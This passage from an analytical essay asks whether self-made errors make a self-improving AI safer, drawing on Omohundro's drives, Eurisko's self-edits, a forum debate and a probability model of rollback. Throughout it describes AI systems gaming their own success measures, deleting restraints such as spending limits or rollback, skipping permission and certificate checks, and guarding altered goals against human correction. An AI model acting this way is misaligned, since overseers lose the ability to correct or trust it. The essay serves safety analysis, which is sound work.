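# Whether Self-Inflicted Errors Make a Self-Improving AI Safer or More Dangerous

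## Kinds of self-inflicted error and what makes one dangerous

A self-improving AI changes its own code, weights, memory, tools or successors to perform better. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such tasks could design better machines, which could then design better ones again. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the usual name for this process, recursive self-improvement, according to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026).

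Any system that rewrites itself will sometimes make mistakes, and people disagree about whether that is reassuring. Some expect careless self-editing to break the system, leaving it unable to hurt anyone. Others worry about the mistakes that leave it working. Self-inflicted mistakes range from ones that crash the system on start-up to ones that give it a slightly wrong idea of what its job is for, so it helps to sort them first.

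### What a self-improving AI can change

Most current systems are built around a large language model, whose behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The ordinary software around the model consists of its starting instructions (the prompt), notes that serve as its memory, tools such as a search engine, and the code that connects these parts. A system can alter the model or any of this software. Changes to the prompt or memory are in plain text, so a person can read and reverse them. Retraining spreads a change across the weights, where nobody can simply read it. A system can also build a successor without changing itself, by writing the training code or training data for a new model. Faults can pass to the successor this way too. Scribner (2026), in *What "RSI" means*, mentions research in which unwanted traits passed from one model to another through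 training data.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) divides self-improvement into a cycle of four stages. The system diagnoses a weakness, generates candidate changes, evaluates them with an acceptance test, and installs the ones that pass. The process becomes recursive when the system can also apply the cycle to the cycle itself, for instance by revising how it generates or evaluates changes.

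They write this as h = A(B, E), where E is the system's experience, A is the learning system, and h is the policy it learns, or way of acting. B is its inductive bias, the preferences that determine which policy it adopts when several fit the experience equally well. In ordinary machine learning, engineers fix B in advance and only h changes. A self-improving system also revises B, using an update function U, and a recursive one revises U as well. A fault in h spoils a way of acting, a fault in B can spoil whatever the system learns afterwards, and a fault in U can spoil every later revision of B.

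### How far companies had automated this by late 2026

No company had handed the whole model development cycle to an AI, though the leading ones had handed over large parts of it. How close they were to recursive self-improvement depends on the definition. *What is recursive self-improvement?* (Fortune, 2026) reports that some companies apply the term to any feedback from an AI into model development, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process.

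Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging as of May, and said of full self-improvement, "We are not there yet." In September, it reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude was leading 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a high-level instruction under human supervision. Yang Chen (2026), who covered the same figures for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, put the share in February at under 1% and added that Claude had not reached full autonomy in any of the work measured.

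OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work, and that the company conceded it does not yet know how to reach full, aligned self-improvement safely. The agents' skills are uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a trained model.

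The best outside estimate of the combined effect comes from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities and spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, still read the report as showing that Anthropic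 had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, though Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" that threshold.

For errors, the exact multiple matters less than who writes the changes and who checks them. People still choose the goals and decide what to deploy, but an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The reviewer is useful, since those bugs had got past some very good engineers, but it would have missed the rest.

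### Whose standard makes it an error

A self-inflicted error is an unintended result of a change the system made to itself, judged against the purpose of that change. This definition excludes sabotage, ordinary task failures not caused by a self-made change, and engineers' mistakes, such as the bug at OpenAI that reversed the reward for a language model in training.

However, the system's purpose can differ from the one its designers intended. Suppose a company wants an AI that keeps customers happy, but training produces one that tries to stop them cancelling by any means, including deceit. While reorganising its memory, the system accidentally loses this goal, and afterwards it merely answers people's questions. Judged by the goal it had, this is about the worst thing that could have happened, but for the designers it is lucky. Conversely, if the same system deletes a spending limit because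 the limit slows it down, the change does exactly what the system intended, but the designers would consider it a serious fault.

We can infer little about safety just from knowing that a system has made a mistake by its own standards. We also need to know what the mistake damaged.

### Five kinds of error

| Kind | What it damages | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ability error | The system's competence | An agent accumulates so many stored skills that it retrieves the wrong ones and does its tasks worse, a risk that Pu and colleagues describe |
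| Goal error | What the system aims at, with competence largely intact | "Reduce the number of faults" becomes "reduce the number of faults reported" |
| Measurement error | How the system judges its own success or its next version | Scores on the acceptance test rise while correctness on an outside check falls, also from Pu and colleagues |
| Consistency error | The predictability of its conduct between similar situations | After an update the system refuses a request in English and carries it out in French |
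| Restraint error | A limit on its actions, or a means by which people could correct it | A revision of the update procedure disables rollback, the restoring of an earlier version |

An ability error is disabling if it leaves the system unable to function. Of the errors in the table, only a disabling error is enough by itself to make a system safe. Any of the five can also be silent, meaning that the tests in use do not reveal it.

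These kinds of error overlap in practice. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites both a second, working agent and its own method of improvement. The experimenters tampered with the benchmark by including tasks that used self-signed security certificates, which a program's normal identity check would reject. The rewriting agent then added a standing instruction to skip the check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for new, harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. The error began as misleading evidence about success (measurement) and ended as a missing safeguard (restraint). Because the experimenters caused the error deliberately, the experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen unprompted. It does show that a fault can persist after its cause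 is gone, and that further self-improvement may not remove it.

### What makes an error dangerous

How dangerous a system is after an error depends on how much it can still do, what it uses that ability for, and whether people can notice the fault and then repair or stop the system. These factors interact, so we can't score them separately and add up the scores. A system that can do nothing is harmless whatever its aims, but a partial loss of ability protects people only if it removes an ability the harm requires, and many harms require very little ability.

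Suppose an agent that maintains a company's servers shortens its own memory file to run faster. The old file contained notes on an ageing database, an instruction to cut storage costs without ever deleting backups, and an order to record every deletion in a log that staff read. Of these, the shortened file keeps only the instruction to cut storage costs. The agent is now less capable, because it mishandles the old database. It has also started deleting backups without recording the deletions. Being less capable doesn't stop it from doing this, because deleting a file takes only one command. Meanwhile, storage costs, the figure its managers watch, have fallen.

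If the same edit had erased the agent's knowledge of how to log in to the servers, the danger would have ended immediately. An ability error can therefore cause a disaster or prevent one, depending on which ability is lost.

Ability errors tend to get noticed, as when somebody eventually complains about the database. A competent system pursuing a wrong aim can appear to do good work for a long time, and monitoring figures don't establish how often this goes undetected. Yang reports that Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion agent decisions the company analysed for August, and rightly warns that this is not an error rate. A low figure could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss things.

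### The two views

The argument that self-inflicted errors make a self-improving AI safer starts from the difficulty of improving a complicated machine. Improvement takes a long series of changes that all work, and many more changes would break the machine than improve it. A system careless enough to corrupt its goals should be just as careless with the parts it uses to think, so it should break down well before it becomes very capable. People who argue this way can point to Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that rewrote its own rules and sometimes crippled itself. They conclude that any system that did become very capable would have to be careful enough to preserve its goals.

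Salvaggio similarly compares a closed loop of self-improvement to a microphone placed too near its own speaker, where the signal feeds back until only noise remains. This is an argument against runaway growth, but a system that stops improving at today's level can still do a good deal of damage.

On the opposing view, careless errors don't make the system safer, because testing removes the ones that would weaken it. The acceptance test measures performance, so it catches a version that has obviously stopped working, and a rollback restores the old one. The changes that survive score well, but some of them have damaged something the test doesn't cover, such as the system's goal, the metric used to judge it, or its off switch. Over many rounds, this produces a capable system with the faults that matter for safety.

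The danger depends largely on whether self-inflicted errors damage an AI's ability and its aims together. If they do, its failing ability acts as a safeguard by stopping it before it does wider harm. Testing that repairs the ability but leaves the aims damaged removes this safeguard.

### Why a system would change itself and guard its goals

The comforting view assumes that a capable system would modify itself carefully. The best-known argument for this comes from the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) asked whether such systems would still behave as their makers intended after many generations of change, and concluded that they would converge on the rational agent of economic theory, with drives towards efficiency, self-preservation, resources and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) set out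 the part of the argument that concerns self-modification. A "drive" here means a tendency that appears in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracts it.

The reasoning starts from a system that has a goal and can predict the effects of changing itself. A more capable version would achieve more of the goal, so self-improvement is worthwhile for almost any goal. To choose well among changes, the system also has to be clear about what it wants. In a talk also titled *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), Omohundro gave the example of a chess player that must also play checkers. When the two conflict, it has to decide how much each is worth. Having to weigh goals this way pushes the system towards a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number so that the system can rank them.

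The system guards its goal because it judges any proposed change by the goal it has now. If the chess player turned into a pure checkers player, it would win no more games of chess, so by its present standard the change is a loss. A corrupted gauge that reported false wins would also be a loss by that standard. Omohundro therefore expected almost all such systems, apart from a few exceptional designs, to protect both their utility functions and their means of measuring utility. A change that stopped the system working or misstated its goals would be a catastrophe from its current point of view, so it has reason to study a modification closely before making it.

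This is a good argument that the system has a motive to avoid errors, but it can only avoid the errors it foresees. The motive extends to protecting its ability, goals and measurement, but gives it no reason to preserve a restraint that its designers added from outside and that only gets in the way of the goal. The motive also applies whether the goal is good or bad. If an early error has already changed the goal, the system will protect the changed goal, and people who try to correct it will be working against the system's own precautions.

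It is also unclear how far Omohundro's account fits the systems now used to improve AI. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement refers to, and there is no obvious answer for a company's development process, which involves thousands of agents and human supervisors. An agent that rewrites another agent's instructions to raise a benchmark score need not have any lasting goal that the rewrite could threaten, so it may lack the reason for care that Omohundro described.

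## The argument that a careless self-improver disables itself

The reassuring view of self-inflicted errors rests on four premises:

1. Most random or ill-understood changes to a complex program harm it.
2. A careless system makes many such changes to itself.
3. The harm to its ability accumulates.
4. A system without ability cannot cause a catastrophe.

If all four hold, a careless self-improver ruins itself before it becomes dangerous. Simple arithmetic shows why this is persuasive. Suppose each change has a 1% chance of breaking something essential that nobody repairs. The chance of surviving n changes is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after 100 changes and less than 1% after 500. A system that needed thousands of changes to become dangerous would almost certainly break first.

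This calculation assumes that every change carries the same risk and that damage is never repaired. Eurisko, an early program that edited its own rules, is a good test of both assumptions because its programmer recorded what went wrong.

### How Eurisko changed its own rules

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived Eurisko in 1976. According to *EURISKO* (1983), his earlier program AM explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM did well until it reached areas where it needed new heuristics and could not produce them. Lenat designed Eurisko to discover heuristics as well as facts. It stored each heuristic as a record with labelled fields for when the rule applied, what it did and how useful it had been. It stored concepts such as prime numbers in the same type of record, so a rule could modify another rule as easily as it could modify a concept.

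Lenat traces one such change step by step. Eurisko had often used a heuristic, H12, successfully, and another heuristic recommended generalising anything with that kind of record. H12 had a quick test for possible relevance that joined several conditions with AND. Eurisko made a copy that used OR instead. The copy passed its relevance test much more often than H12 but was useful no more often. Eurisko detected this, deleted the copy, and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake, such as one against ever replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Most of these were likely to be too sweeping, so the program followed each one only some of the time and recorded the results. One of them, and a variant of another, became permanent.

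Eurisko also had some successes. It designed the fleets that won the 1981 and 1982 national tournaments of Traveller, a space-combat game, although nobody on the project had played the game before the first tournament. However, after about every 12 hours of machine time, Lenat went through the program's work, deleting heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%, and thought neither could have won alone. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* likewise credits the program with discovering its own design principles "with some help from its inventor". We therefore don't know how Eurisko would have fared if Lenat had left it alone for a month.

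### The faults Eurisko gave itself

Lenat had let Eurisko edit its own control code, which chose what to work on next, so that it could improve that code. This always caused bugs, which he blamed on a poor grasp of programming and of models of learning.

Eurisko did little better with the rest of its code. Its programming language, Lisp, has two common comparison functions. EQUAL checks whether two structures have the same contents, while the faster EQ checks, roughly, whether they are the same object in memory. Eurisko found that EQ could sometimes replace EQUAL and began making the substitution in its own code. Lenat reports occasional improvements, but most of the substitutions were bugs. By analysing the difference between the two functions, the program then rediscovered atoms, the indivisible items from which Lisp builds its structures. This led to the clearest disabling error in Lenat's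 account. Eurisko could now overwrite part of an atom's internal data, which destroyed the environment it was running in, and Lenat found this hard to prevent.

Other faults left the program running. One of the first heuristics it wrote, H59, quickly reached a usefulness score of 999 out of 1,000. Lenat was excited but could not see what was so good about it. After monitoring it carefully, he found that whenever the program made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This is a measurement error, since Eurisko's record of what was useful had become wrong. It was difficult to prevent because the heuristics had full access to the program's code, including any safeguard he put there. He eventually moved a small layer of code out of their reach.

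On another occasion, during what Lenat called a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko produced a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics. This heuristic was machine-made too, and Eurisko happened to eliminate it among the first, which solved the problem. This is a small example of the self-disabling argument, but the error removed itself only because of the order in which Eurisko made its deletions.

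Eurisko could catch many ability errors without help. For instance, it timed its own rules, and Lenat reports that it often found and fixed rules it had written in which the quick preliminary test took longer than the full test. But a person had to find H59, because H59 had corrupted the scores Eurisko would have used to find a bad heuristic.

Some of the better-known stories about Eurisko go beyond what Lenat reported. In a 2018 forum debate, one participant said that the program gave itself cancer and that its programmer had to notice it had died and restart it. The closest thing in Lenat's paper is the damage to Lisp's atoms, and he describes no such restart. Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg write in a wiki article that the tournament's organisers changed the rules a week before the second contest, and afterwards told Lenat they would cancel the event if he entered again. Lenat reports the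 rule changes but not the one-week notice or the threat, and he writes that he is looking forward to the 1983 contest. The threat could have come after he finished revising the paper in October 1982, but without a better source it is only an anecdote.

### Do most changes do harm?

Lenat's experience supports the claim that most random changes harm a complex program. He described large programs as having thousands of pieces in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", so a random change will probably cause an error. His simulation of biological evolution made almost no progress while the mutations were random.

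However, the failure rate depended heavily on how Lenat had built the program. At first each heuristic consisted of two large blocks of code, some more than a page long, and Eurisko's edits nearly always produced rules that were useless or worse. Lenat gradually broke these blocks into small pieces with known purposes. As the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, the same editing operations began to produce a high proportion of good heuristics. The evolution simulation also progressed rapidly once heuristics guided the mutations.

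Modern neural networks are a more extreme case. Engineers train them by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces a measured error. Nobody checks these adjustments one at a time or understands most of them individually, yet together they produce a very capable system. The premise about "random or ill-understood" changes therefore conflates two kinds of change. Random changes usually do harm, but changes that nobody understands can be useful if a good measurement guides them, and self-improving systems do steer their changes.

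A low success rate also needn't hurt a system that throws its failures away. When Eurisko worked on circuit design, it found an interesting device about once in every 500 plausible candidates. The other 499 used computer time but did not make the program worse.

The effect of a mistake also depends on where in the system it falls. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's notes on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, gives the example of a GPS. If you put its wires in the wrong places, it probably won't work, but if you type in the wrong address, it will competently direct you to the wrong place. The notes suggest that an error at a high level of abstraction, where the user gives instructions without needing to know how the parts work, is more likely to misdirect a system than to break it.

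Many current agents mostly edit their prompts, their memory files and the instructions they pass to other agents. They can make many mistakes there without damaging the underlying model. People who expect a careless self-improver to break down seem to assume that it modifies the model itself.

Eurisko roughly fits this pattern. Its edits to raw Lisp code tended to cause bugs, whereas H59 and the rule for eliminating machine-made heuristics arose among the small, labelled pieces that Lenat had made easy to edit. Anyone who wants self-improvement to work will engineer the system so that self-editing is less likely to crash it. Eurisko suggests that this engineering can leave more room for edits that misdirect the system, though one program from the early 1980s can't establish a general rule.

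Carelessness also need not be uniform, which weakens the premise that a careless system makes many harmful changes. If a benchmark measures speed and accuracy, a system can be careful about both and careless about everything else. To conclude that it will ruin its own ability, we have to assume that it is careless about ability in particular, which is what its developers are most likely to test.

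### Does the damage accumulate?

A self-improver is much more likely to survive its own errors if something repairs the damage. Suppose an acceptance test catches 99 of every 100 breaking changes, and a rollback undoes them. The risk per change falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of getting through 500 changes rises from under 1% to about 95%. The H12 episode was a small example of such a repair, and Eurisko learned something from it. The test protects only what it covers, so silent errors can still build up.

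The 2018 forum debate was about whether this kind of repair is good enough. It began with a post by the user zhukeepa, which Shah (2018) summarised in *Alignment Newsletter #13*. zhukeepa argued that a recursively self-improving AI needs "zero-shot reasoning" to preserve its values, which means proving in advance, under some reasonable assumptions, that each change is good. On this view, thinking very hard about a change and going ahead if it finds no objection isn't enough. The standard is so high that a system capable of such reasoning could, for example, observe Earth for one day and then build a spacecraft that lands on Mars.

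Rohin Shah, the AI safety researcher who wrote the newsletter, thought self-modification required great care but generally not a proof. He agreed that we should worry if an AI were maximising a utility function and changes tended to push that function in a random direction. But he expected powerful AI systems not to look like explicit maximisers. Making one component of such a system worse would probably make the system perform worse, while leaving it competent enough to notice and undo the change. His public example was OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that played the video game Dota 2 and had started to beat amateur players. A version with a serious bug in its code had still learned to beat humans.

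The example can support either side, and elsewhere in the same issue Shah called it "not encouraging for safety". In the forum discussion he mentioned an OpenAI bug that gave the bots a negative reward for reaching level 25, so the mistake was in what they were learning to aim for. In a video game, such a mistake makes the bots play somewhat worse, but a capable system with a slightly wrong reward could do much more damage outside a game.

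Another participant suspected that systems often survive serious bugs only because a second bug cancels the first. The example was a program that trains in the wrong direction towards a goal that also has the wrong sign, which works until somebody corrects one of the two mistakes. Shah replied that you would notice the failure immediately, and would then either go back to the version with both bugs or find the remaining one.

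Whether Shah is right depends on who tests the system's changes and what standard they use. Imagine a system that is supposed to prevent power cuts. Because of a sign error, its written goal is to maximise them, but a second sign error makes its planner choose the worst plan by that goal, so it prevents power cuts very well. Then it reviews its own code and repairs the planner. If an engineer tests the repaired version on a simulated grid, Shah is right, because the engineer sees the power cuts and reverses the change. But if the system runs its own acceptance test and scores each version by the written goal, the repaired version scores far better than the old one and passes.

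The same critic worried about changes whose effects the system cannot foresee. An AI might wrongly believe that a change will affect only its actions and not its values, and so expect its future self to regret any bad result and fix it, when the change will also remove the regret. Or each change might look worthwhile on its own, while accepting every change at that level of confidence leads to disaster. If a system is 99.9% sure of each change, and its confidence is justified, the chance that a thousand changes all go well is 37%. The same arithmetic makes the self-disabling argument persuasive, but the part that eventually breaks could be the system's goal.

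Shah answered that an AI could take precautions, such as testing the change on a copy of itself in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment. He expected self-modification to emerge from general reasoning, in a system that understood how its parts fitted together and knew that a change might damage its ability to fix later problems. He was much more pessimistic about self-modification procedures that researchers install, which he thought would either let bad changes through or be so strict that the system never changed. Many self-improving agents now follow a cycle of proposing, testing and installing changes that looks a lot like such a procedure, so Shah's optimism may not extend to them.

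zhukeepa, for his part, was less worried about random changes to a utility function than about "daemons", processes inside an AI that do useful work to gain influence and later turn against it. He doubted that an AI could safely revise its plans millions or billions of times unless its way of evaluating them was extraordinarily robust. Shah accepted that such processes might exploit bugs, but thought the problem needed research of its own and that zero-shot reasoning would not solve it.

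Shah's position is reassuring for a different reason than the self-disabling argument, and the two reasons can't both apply to the same changes. The self-disabling argument depends on bad changes piling up until the system stops working. If the system notices and undoes whatever makes it worse, its ability doesn't decay, and its own carelessness won't make it harmless.

### Benign and malignant failure

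The remaining premise, that a system without ability cannot cause a catastrophe, is true. Bostrom draws a related distinction between benign and malignant failures. *Superintelligence 12* summarises a malignant failure as one that involves human extinction, in contrast with the many failures in which the AI doesn't do much. A malignant failure leaves no opportunity to try again. It also requires a great deal of success, because the developers must have built an agent of unprecedented competence.

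This argument partly supports the view that self-inflicted errors make a self-improving AI safer. Most badly flawed AI projects will just fail to work, and a program that destroys its own environment, as Eurisko did, is not a sign of coming catastrophe. Anyone predicting a catastrophe has to explain how the system became competent enough to cause one despite its errors.

But the distinction only identifies which failures are survivable, and we also need to know how likely the others are. A rocket that blows up on the launch pad can't fall on a town, but the engineers will keep working until one flies. Likewise, a company whose AI has disabled itself will restore it and try again. *Superintelligence 12* leaves open whether a project that fails would probably have succeeded enough for its AI to take over.

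An AI can also become very capable before it makes a serious error. One reader in the reading group's discussion proposed adding "value drift" to Bostrom's list of malignant failures. The term refers to changes to an AI's code after which it no longer does what people asked. A system might make a thousand good changes and then one bad one. Much would have gone right, as Bostrom's account requires, but the earlier successes would be no evidence that the latest change was safe.

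Careless self-improvers could also still be unsafe to run even if they rarely become competent enough for a malignant failure, because an AI can do a lot of harm without causing human extinction.

### Too confused to be dangerous?

The AI researcher Richard Loosemore made a related argument about errors in understanding rather than in code. He considered an AI that is told to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, over their loud objections. To do this, it would have to disregard most of what it knew about happiness and what its makers had meant. Loosemore argued that a system capable of such a blunder would make the same kind of mistake throughout its reasoning, and so never become intelligent enough to be a threat. If he is right, a self-inflicted error that badly confused an AI about its purpose would also make it incompetent.

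A participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 12* made a similar point about an order to make ten paperclips and then stop, without killing anyone or disturbing the world. The participant asked why we should think an AI that can't understand the part about not killing anyone can understand the part about paperclips.

The usual reply is that an AI can understand an intention without sharing it. In one of Bostrom's examples, people ask an AI to make them smile, and it manipulates their facial muscles. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a sufficiently smart AI would know what they had meant, but its goal would still be to make them smile, so the knowledge would not change what it did.

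People behave like this too, as the Traveller tournament shows. Under the game's rules, the first hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 on board, so that the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Eurisko had no common sense and no information about the purpose of the rules, but Lenat knew they were supposed to imitate real combat. He entered the fleet anyway because his goal was to win.

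The reply defeats Loosemore's argument as a general claim, but the argument still has some force for systems that use the same understanding to interpret their instructions and to carry them out. A language model uses one network for both. If retraining damaged that network so badly that it could no longer follow a plain instruction to keep the backups, it would probably misread many other things too, and people would notice. The argument is much weaker when the aim is stored elsewhere, such as in a reward, a benchmark score or one line of a memory file. A self-improving agent can change any of these without changing the network, so deleting the line from the memory file, for example, wouldn't make the model worse at reading.

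## Which errors survive testing and repeated attempts

Testing removes the self-inflicted errors that hurt performance, so after enough rounds most of the remaining errors are ones that performance tests can't detect.

Anyone who keeps what works and replaces what doesn't is filtering, even without a sophisticated acceptance test or automatic rollback. Lenat did this when he repaired Eurisko by hand.

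However, the filter sorts errors by their effect on the score, which doesn't quite separate ability errors from goal errors. An agent whose new goal makes it neglect its work will score badly, and its managers will probably undo the change. An ability error can pass if the test never uses that ability.

### Faults that build up unnoticed

In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) compared bugs in self-improving software to mutations in living things. A lethal mutation dies with its carrier, but one that doesn't affect survival can spread and persist. Similarly, he wrote, bugs that don't harm performance are very hard to detect and may build on each other from generation to generation. Eventually there are enough of them to make the system malfunction, misjudge the quality of its successors or break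 down completely.

Rollback works well when the latest change caused the failure, but much less well when that change only exposed an old fault. Suppose an early version of a purchasing agent rounds all prices down to the nearest dollar. This hardly matters while the agent buys office furniture. But if a later version still rounds down and rents computing time for a fraction of a cent per second, it will treat that time as free. Restoring the previous version won't help, because it rounds down too.

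Yampolskiy listed accumulated bugs as an obstacle to self-improvement, alongside the physical limits of computing, and not as a way for a system to become dangerous. If the bugs end in a complete breakdown, that supports the view that self-inflicted errors make a system safer, though the system may have been capable for a long time before it breaks. Misjudging successors is more worrying, because a system that can no longer tell a good version from a bad one may also start accepting errors that reduce its abilities.

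He also pointed out that any change that improves a program in one area makes it worse in another. If one version is better at chess and another at poker, somebody has to decide how much each game counts. These weights are implicit in an acceptance test, and anything with no weight can get worse without lowering the score.

### A model with invented numbers

A small model with hypothetical numbers shows how much rollback matters. Suppose a system makes n = 50 changes to itself, and the result of one change doesn't affect the next. Each change disables the system with probability c = 0.05, silently alters its goals with probability g = 0.005, and otherwise does no harm. Disabling errors are therefore ten times as common as goal errors.

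If nobody can undo a disabling error, the chance that the system still works after 50 changes is

(1 − c)ⁿ = 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 7.7%.

The chance that it works and also has its original goals is (1 − c − g)ⁿ = 0.945⁵⁰, or about 5.9%. Subtracting gives the chance of a working system with altered goals:

(1 − c)ⁿ − (1 − c − g)ⁿ ≈ 1.8%.

So far the model favours the people who expect careless systems to ruin themselves. More than nine in ten do.

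Now suppose that a rollback undoes every disabling change, and the system tries again until it finds a change that leaves it working. Every system then completes its 50 changes in working order. Among the changes that remain, the share that alter the goals is g/(1 − c), or about 0.53%. The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

1 − [1 − g/(1 − c)]ⁿ ≈ 23%.

If the tests also catch a fraction d = 0.9 of the goal errors, and a rollback undoes those too, the chance falls to

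1 − [1 − (1 − d)g/(1 − c − dg)]ⁿ ≈ 2.6%.

A working system is as likely to have altered goals with rollback as without it. Without rollback, 7.7% of systems survived, and 1.8% both survived and had altered goals, so 23% of the survivors were altered. The share with rollback is also 23%. The overall risk of altered goals rose from 1.8% to 23% because rollback makes working systems 13 times as common, including those with altered goals.

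A company without rollback would get the same result if it restarted from the original system after every breakdown. It would need about 13 runs on average to get one that survived all 50 changes, and the survivor would again have a 23% chance of altered goals. Rollback requires about 53 attempted changes, compared with about 240 for complete restarts.

The test that catches 90% of goal errors is very valuable, but the risk still builds up as the system keeps changing itself. After 500 changes instead of 50, the chance of altered goals is back to 23%. To keep the risk the same, a system that makes ten times as many changes needs a test that misses one-tenth the share of errors.

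### What the independence assumption hides

In the model, disabling errors and goal errors are separate events, and each change is independent of the others. Real errors can occur together. A clumsy edit that alters the goal may also break something obvious, and an ordinary performance test will then catch both. This is the most hopeful possibility, and the 23% is too high to the extent that it is true. The figure also counts every alteration to the goal, including trivial ones and ones that happen to be beneficial.

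Other omissions make the model too optimistic. Once a system's goals have changed, it may judge later changes by the new goals, so one error could make the next more likely to pass. The system may also be able to submit the same change repeatedly. If a test misses a given error 10% of the time at random, and the system can try ten times, the error has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of getting through. Anyone relying on such a test should limit the number of attempts.

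The 23% estimate depends most on the assumption that altered goals don't affect the score. Suppose the system produces ten working candidates in every round and installs the one with the highest score. If a goal error makes no difference to the score, the chance of altered goals after 50 rounds is still 23%. If the error always raises the score enough to win, a round needs only one altered candidate among the ten for altered goals to be installed, and the chance rises to about 93%. If the error always lowers the score, an unaltered candidate will nearly always win, and the chance is close to zero.

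*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that is rewarded. Two coding agents find the same unsafe way around a permission check. One uses it once and keeps no record of it. The other saves it as a reusable skill, gets a high score for completing the task, and uses the skill again. A model trained on that agent's work might also learn the shortcut. An evaluator that rewards finished tasks and overlooks permission violations will keep favouring such changes, so Gong and colleagues suggest accepting a change only if it passes a security check.

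Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, a survey mainly about attacks on such agents, argue that this is the normal case. They cite a finding that safety training reduces a model's reasoning performance, and conclude that selecting for performance tends to remove safety unless the score explicitly includes it. They call this an intrinsic property of optimisation. That seems too strong to me as a general rule about self-improvement, because an agent that lies to its users about finished work will do badly if the score depends on checking the work.

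### Does the world correct goals as well as beliefs?

*AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. It gives a more basic reason to expect ability errors to come to light while goal errors stay hidden. Questions about the world have more or less one right answer, so reality "hits back", in Yudkowsky's phrase, when an AI gets them wrong. If an AI wrongly believes that a bridge will hold, the bridge falls and the prediction fails. If its whole way of forming beliefs is faulty, its predictions fail in many places, and training can correct the fault.

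He argues that nothing similar happens with goals. Many different goals are internally consistent, and a system with accurate beliefs and a wrong goal gets no surprises. Training penalizes bad behavior in the cases it covers, but a goal can fit all those cases and still be wrong elsewhere. He adds that general ability has a fairly simple core that works in many settings, while alignment, meaning having the aims people intended, has no such core, so he expects ability to carry over to new situations further than alignment does. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favored our ancestors only for reproducing, yet their descendants flew to the Moon and invented contraception.

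This would mean that acting in the world tests a self-improving system's abilities, but its aims are tested only where someone has built a test for them.

One objection is that human feedback also corrects models. Developers train models on human preferences as well as on facts, so a model that gives cruel advice gets a low score, just as one that gives false answers does. The usual reply is that training corrects a model according to its score, which only approximates what people want, and a system can raise its score by fooling its raters. Critics answer that human judgement is unreliable mostly in borderline cases, and that nearly everyone would reject a plan if they understood that it would kill a lot of people. The disagreement is then about whether people, perhaps with the help of other AI systems, can understand a capable system's plans well enough to judge them.

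A more ambitious objection is that alignment generalises further than ability. Judging a result is usually easier than producing it. Most people can't build a bridge, but they know it shouldn't collapse. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people value, so it can often predict what they would want in a situation it couldn't handle itself. On this view, a system pushed beyond its training would lose competence first and still have roughly the right aims.

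This argument is reasonable when applied to what a language model knows, but it applies less to what survives self-modification. A model could apply good values to thousands of unfamiliar situations and still lose them after a few hundred steps of retraining on something else. Whether it loses them depends on what the retraining rewards, and researchers can test that directly.

### Agents that stopped refusing

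In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured the safety of several self-improving systems before and after they changed. They looked separately at changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow (the sequence of steps and model calls an agent uses to do a task).

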